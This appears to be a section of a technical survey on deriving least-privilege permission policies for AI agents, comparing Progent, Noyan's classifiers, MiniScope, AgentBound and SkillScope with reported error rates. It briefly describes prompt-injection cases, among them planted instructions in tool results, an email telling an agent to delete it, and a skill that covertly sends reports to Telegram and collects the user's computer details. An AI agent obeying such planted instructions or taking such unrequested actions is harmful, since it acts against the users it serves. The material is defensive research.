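Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the researchers approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read.

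An attack rate measures least privilege only indirectly, because it isn't affected by unneeded permissions that none of the test attacks exploited. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues added a hand-written policy that allowed harmless read-only tools in every task, so the results there don't reflect the derived policies alone.

### How often the policy is wrong

A direct count of over-grants requires a list of the permissions each task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, built one for 600 tasks at a fictional software company. A language model that was not given the list of 15 possible permissions wrote requests that employees in six departments might make. In a separate pass, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed, such as reading the database or emailing someone outside the company.

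Noyan's follow-up, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used 500 of the tasks for training and the other 100 to test three ways of predicting the labels.

| What predicts the permissions | Tasks with an over-grant | Tasks with an under-grant |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained on the 500 tasks | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, shown six examples | 42% | 11% |
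| A simple statistical model based on word frequencies | 33% | 43% |

Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system should under-grant on fewer than 10% of tasks and that, averaged across permissions, at least 90% of its grants should be correct. Neither language model met both conditions at any setting. Requiring more confidence before granting a permission reduced over-grants but blocked more legitimate tasks.

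The labels are also uncertain. A reviewer independently labelled 60 of the tasks, then rechecked the disagreements. The model's labels exactly matched the corrected ones on only 85% of tasks, so some of the errors in the table may come from incorrect labels.

A better model wouldn't fix every problem. Permission to read the database, which covers both public and confidential records, accounted for a quarter of RoBERTa's over-grants at its recommended setting. The predictions also rely entirely on the opening request. Noyan gives the example of an agent that reads a ticket about a fault, then finds that it has to inspect the code and run it. The dataset is based on the assumption that a task's needs don't grow in this way, so under-grants are probably more common in long, open-ended work.

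Models make mistakes even when the requirement is already written down. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies (2026)*, a model given one attempt got 62.5% of deny policies wrong. Some passed every syntax check but blocked nothing. The paper also describes rules for "the assigned nurse" that let in every nurse. A team can catch such errors with its list of actions the policy must deny.

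### From the service's own permissions

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account. The service defines scopes, each of which allows a fixed group of operations. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a service's documentation to work out which scopes are broader than others. A scope's name can be a poor guide to its breadth. In Google Calendar, `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.public.readonly` but allows fewer operations.

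The agent submits its plan, and MiniScope looks for the least costly scopes that cover it. Let $O_s$ be the operations that scope $s$ allows, and let $x_s$ be 1 if MiniScope selects that scope and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to minimise

$$\sum_s |O_s|\,x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s:\,m\in O_s} x_s \ge 1$$

for every planned operation $m$. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can give a worse result. Suppose two operations each have their own scope, which allows five operations, and a third scope covers both and allows eight. The separate scopes cost 10 and the shared one costs 8. The formula counts an operation twice if two selected scopes allow it, so the cheapest answer doesn't always allow the fewest different operations.

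MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. Zhu and colleagues compared its choices with those of five language models that received the same plans and documentation. On average, the models' choices allowed between 1.03 and 2.19 times as many operations as MiniScope's, depending on the model and the kind of task. The ratios for the commercial models stayed below 1.5. This comparison uses MiniScope's choices as the correct answer, so it can't reveal mistakes in MiniScope's map of the scopes.

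Zhu and colleagues also found excessive scopes in six of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete messages, although the interface only let users read them. The companies may have corrected these connectors since.

The permissions MiniScope selects are minimal only for the plan it receives. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly determines that this requires full access to Gmail, so the user has to notice that something is wrong. Training an agent to use less authority, as in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, could produce plans that need smaller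 scopes.

MiniScope also can't grant permissions narrower than the service's own scopes. Permission to send a Slack message typically covers everyone in the workspace, so it can't restrict the agent to one recipient.

### From the source code

An agent has no fixed code to analyse, but its tools usually do. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses models to read the code and documentation of MCP servers. For each server, a small model drafts five lists of capabilities, and a stronger model merges them into one manifest, which might include reading files and contacting the network. The server's developer can correct the manifest. When the server starts, the user chooses which folders and web addresses it can access.

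Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9% of the manifests were accurate, but this figure is based on few responses. They sent manifests to the maintainers of 96 popular servers, and about three-quarters never replied. Of the 21 who gave a verdict, 17 accepted the manifest. Even if those 21 were typical, the true rate could be from about 58% to 95%.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 96.5% of the individual capabilities. This figure overstates how closely the manifests matched, because most servers use only a few capabilities and it is easy to agree that a server doesn't use the camera. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest left out a capability that the handwritten one included, so enforcing it would cause breakages.

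In principle, a tool's code shows what the tool could do, including actions that don't appear in its logs. The documentation agent's deployment program contains a rollback function, which a careful reader of the code would find on the first day. A 100-run trial has only a 22% chance of reaching it. But the same program may also contain a function that deletes the whole site, and the code can't show that the agent will need the rollback function and never the deletion function. Code is even less helpful for a tool that runs shell commands.

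*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines code analysis with a form of trial to examine the skills that people install to extend an agent. One real skill records a user's working sessions and graphs them. Its instructions also include sending the report to someone on Telegram, a messaging service, and collecting details of the user's computer. SkillScope checks for such extra actions in four steps.

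1. It maps the actions in the skill's instructions and scripts, and how each one leads to the next.
2. A model picks out actions that don't seem to fit the skill's stated purpose.
3. Another model call writes requests that should lead the agent to each suspicious action. SkillScope runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the action removed.
4. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the agent still did the job without it. SkillScope reports the action if it was unauthorised or unnecessary.

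Wu and colleagues labelled 200 skills by hand, half of which had excessive actions. SkillScope found 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 6 of the others. When a model judged necessity without access to the runs, it found 82 and wrongly flagged 25. Using the runs raised the F1 score from 79.22% to 94.53%. SkillScope also flagged 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or nearly 10%.

SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that the agent takes an excessive action only when the user's request calls for it. In tests, this cut excessive actions by 88.56%. But the condition is an instruction that works only if the agent's model follows it, so the agent still needs a policy that the model can't bypass.

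### Derived and learned policies compared

| Method | Rare cases | Changing tasks | Dependence on a model's judgement | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and failure | Misses needs that no run reached | Needs new runs | Low for exact rules, higher when a model generalises them, as in AgentGuardian | Reviewing denials, repeating runs and removing old rules |
| From the request: Progent and Noyan's classifiers | Misses needs that the request doesn't suggest | A new policy for each request | High | Approving expansions in Progent; relabelling examples for a trained classifier when the permissions change |
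| From the service: MiniScope | Covers them only if the agent plans for them | A new calculation for each plan | None in the calculation, but a model writes the plan | Updating the map when the service changes |
| From a tool's code: AgentBound | Can find functions that no run has used | One manifest covers every task | High for the draft, which the developer can correct | A new manifest for each version |
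| From code and replay: SkillScope | Reaches those that its generated requests trigger | Judges each action against particular requests | High, in both screening and judging | About 47,000 tokens for each skill, repeated for new versions |

The error rates of derived and learned policies aren't directly comparable. After a 100-run trial, the documentation agent's policy would break only about 0.6% of later runs, far fewer than in Noyan's tests. But that rate is low because the policy keeps the permissions for every earlier task, so nearly every run has some it doesn't need. A policy written for one request lacks these extra permissions, which help prevent failures. None of these studies compares a derived policy with one learned from trial runs on the same agent and tasks.

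Changing tasks mid-session causes a further problem, because the agent's context may already contain planted instructions that could influence the model writing the next policy. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the context and deriving the policy again. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned.

### A derived draft, a trial and an upper limit

The methods produce different errors, which is a good reason to combine them. A derived policy can serve as the first draft, a trial can correct it, and a hand-written limit can restrict both.

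Suppose the draft has a chance $m$ of leaving out a permission that a run needs with probability $p$. If the draft's mistakes have nothing to do with how rare a need is, the chance that the permission is still missing after $n$ trial runs is

$$m(1-p)^n.$$

With an invented value of $m = 0.2$, the documentation agent's policy would lack the rollback permission after 100 runs about 16% of the time, compared with 78% for the trial alone. The assumption is more plausible for a draft based on code than for one based on the request. A request to correct the installation page doesn't suggest that the deployment might fail, so a model reading only the request is likely to miss rollback for much the same reason as a short trial.

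The trial is less useful for removing excess permissions from the draft. The agent might use neither its permission to restore the previous site nor its permission to delete the site, so lack of use doesn't show which one to remove. Someone has to set the upper limit to exclude deleting the site.

The upper limit can be wrong too. Noyan first set limits for each department from the company's policy, and 46 of the generated tasks needed more than those limits allowed. Most of these requests were reasonable. The finance department, for example, needed the issue tracker. After three changes to the limits and two clarifications of the policy, a new set of tasks produced only three conflicts. A team can write imaginary tasks like these to test its own limits before the agent runs.

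Rules against combining permissions can also block legitimate tasks. One of Noyan's rules removed web access from any agent that could also read uploaded files. The rule blocked 31% of the data analysts' tasks when applied to their department's full set of permissions, though none of those tasks needed both permissions. Noyan proposes applying such rules only when an agent actually tries to use both, but hasn't tested this.

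Progent's hand-written policy overrides the one that the model writes for a task, both in what it allows and in what it forbids. If a team allows a tool in the hand-written policy, the model can't remove it for a task that doesn't need it. A hand-written policy meant as an upper limit should therefore consist mainly of prohibitions.

Researchers have tested several partial combinations.

| Combination | Evidence |
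|---|---|
| Code analysis, then runs with the action removed | Tested on 200 skills, where wrongly flagged skills fell from 25 to 6 |
| A policy from the request, with a person reviewing it and its expansions | Tested on AgentDojo, where no attack succeeded |
| A department limit and a trained classifier | Tested on 100 written tasks, without running an agent |
| A manifest from code, corrected by the developer | Drafts tested, with verdicts from 21 maintainers |
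| Rules proposed by a model and rules mined from access logs | Tested on general IT and financial services data, without agents |
| A classifier that only observes while the agent works | Proposed by Noyan |
| A derived draft, corrected by trial, under a hand-written limit | Not tested as a whole in any of these studies |

The department limit and the classifier together removed 84.4% of the permissions that an agent with all 15 would hold, weighted by risk. The limit alone removed 27.9%. These figures include permissions that the agent needed, and 23% of tasks lacked at least one of these.

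*Generation, Not Selection (2026)* tests combining a model's proposals with mined rules. Each dataset had nine correct rules, and the researchers repeated the test five times. For general IT, the model alone recovered an average of 91% of the rules, and adding mined rules raised the average to 96%. For financial services, the average rose from 82% to 98%. In one run, the model missed a rule because a broader one fitted the same 54 recorded accesses equally well. The documentation team had the same problem with its five recorded files, and a better model wouldn't have solved it.

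Noyan's observing classifier comes closest to correcting a derived draft by trial. The agent would work with everything its department may use, while the classifier logged each action it would have denied. Noyan compares this to SELinux's permissive mode. Each logged action would be either one the draft should have allowed or one the agent shouldn't have taken, and a person would have to decide which. As in any open trial, the agent could misuse its extra permissions in the meantime.

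Deriving a draft is cheap enough to repeat. Bühler and colleagues spent $99.25 generating two manifests for each of 296 servers, or about 34 cents per server. When one of the documentation agent's tools changes, the team can derive a new draft and compare it with the old one. If a function has appeared or disappeared, the team knows which tasks to run again first.
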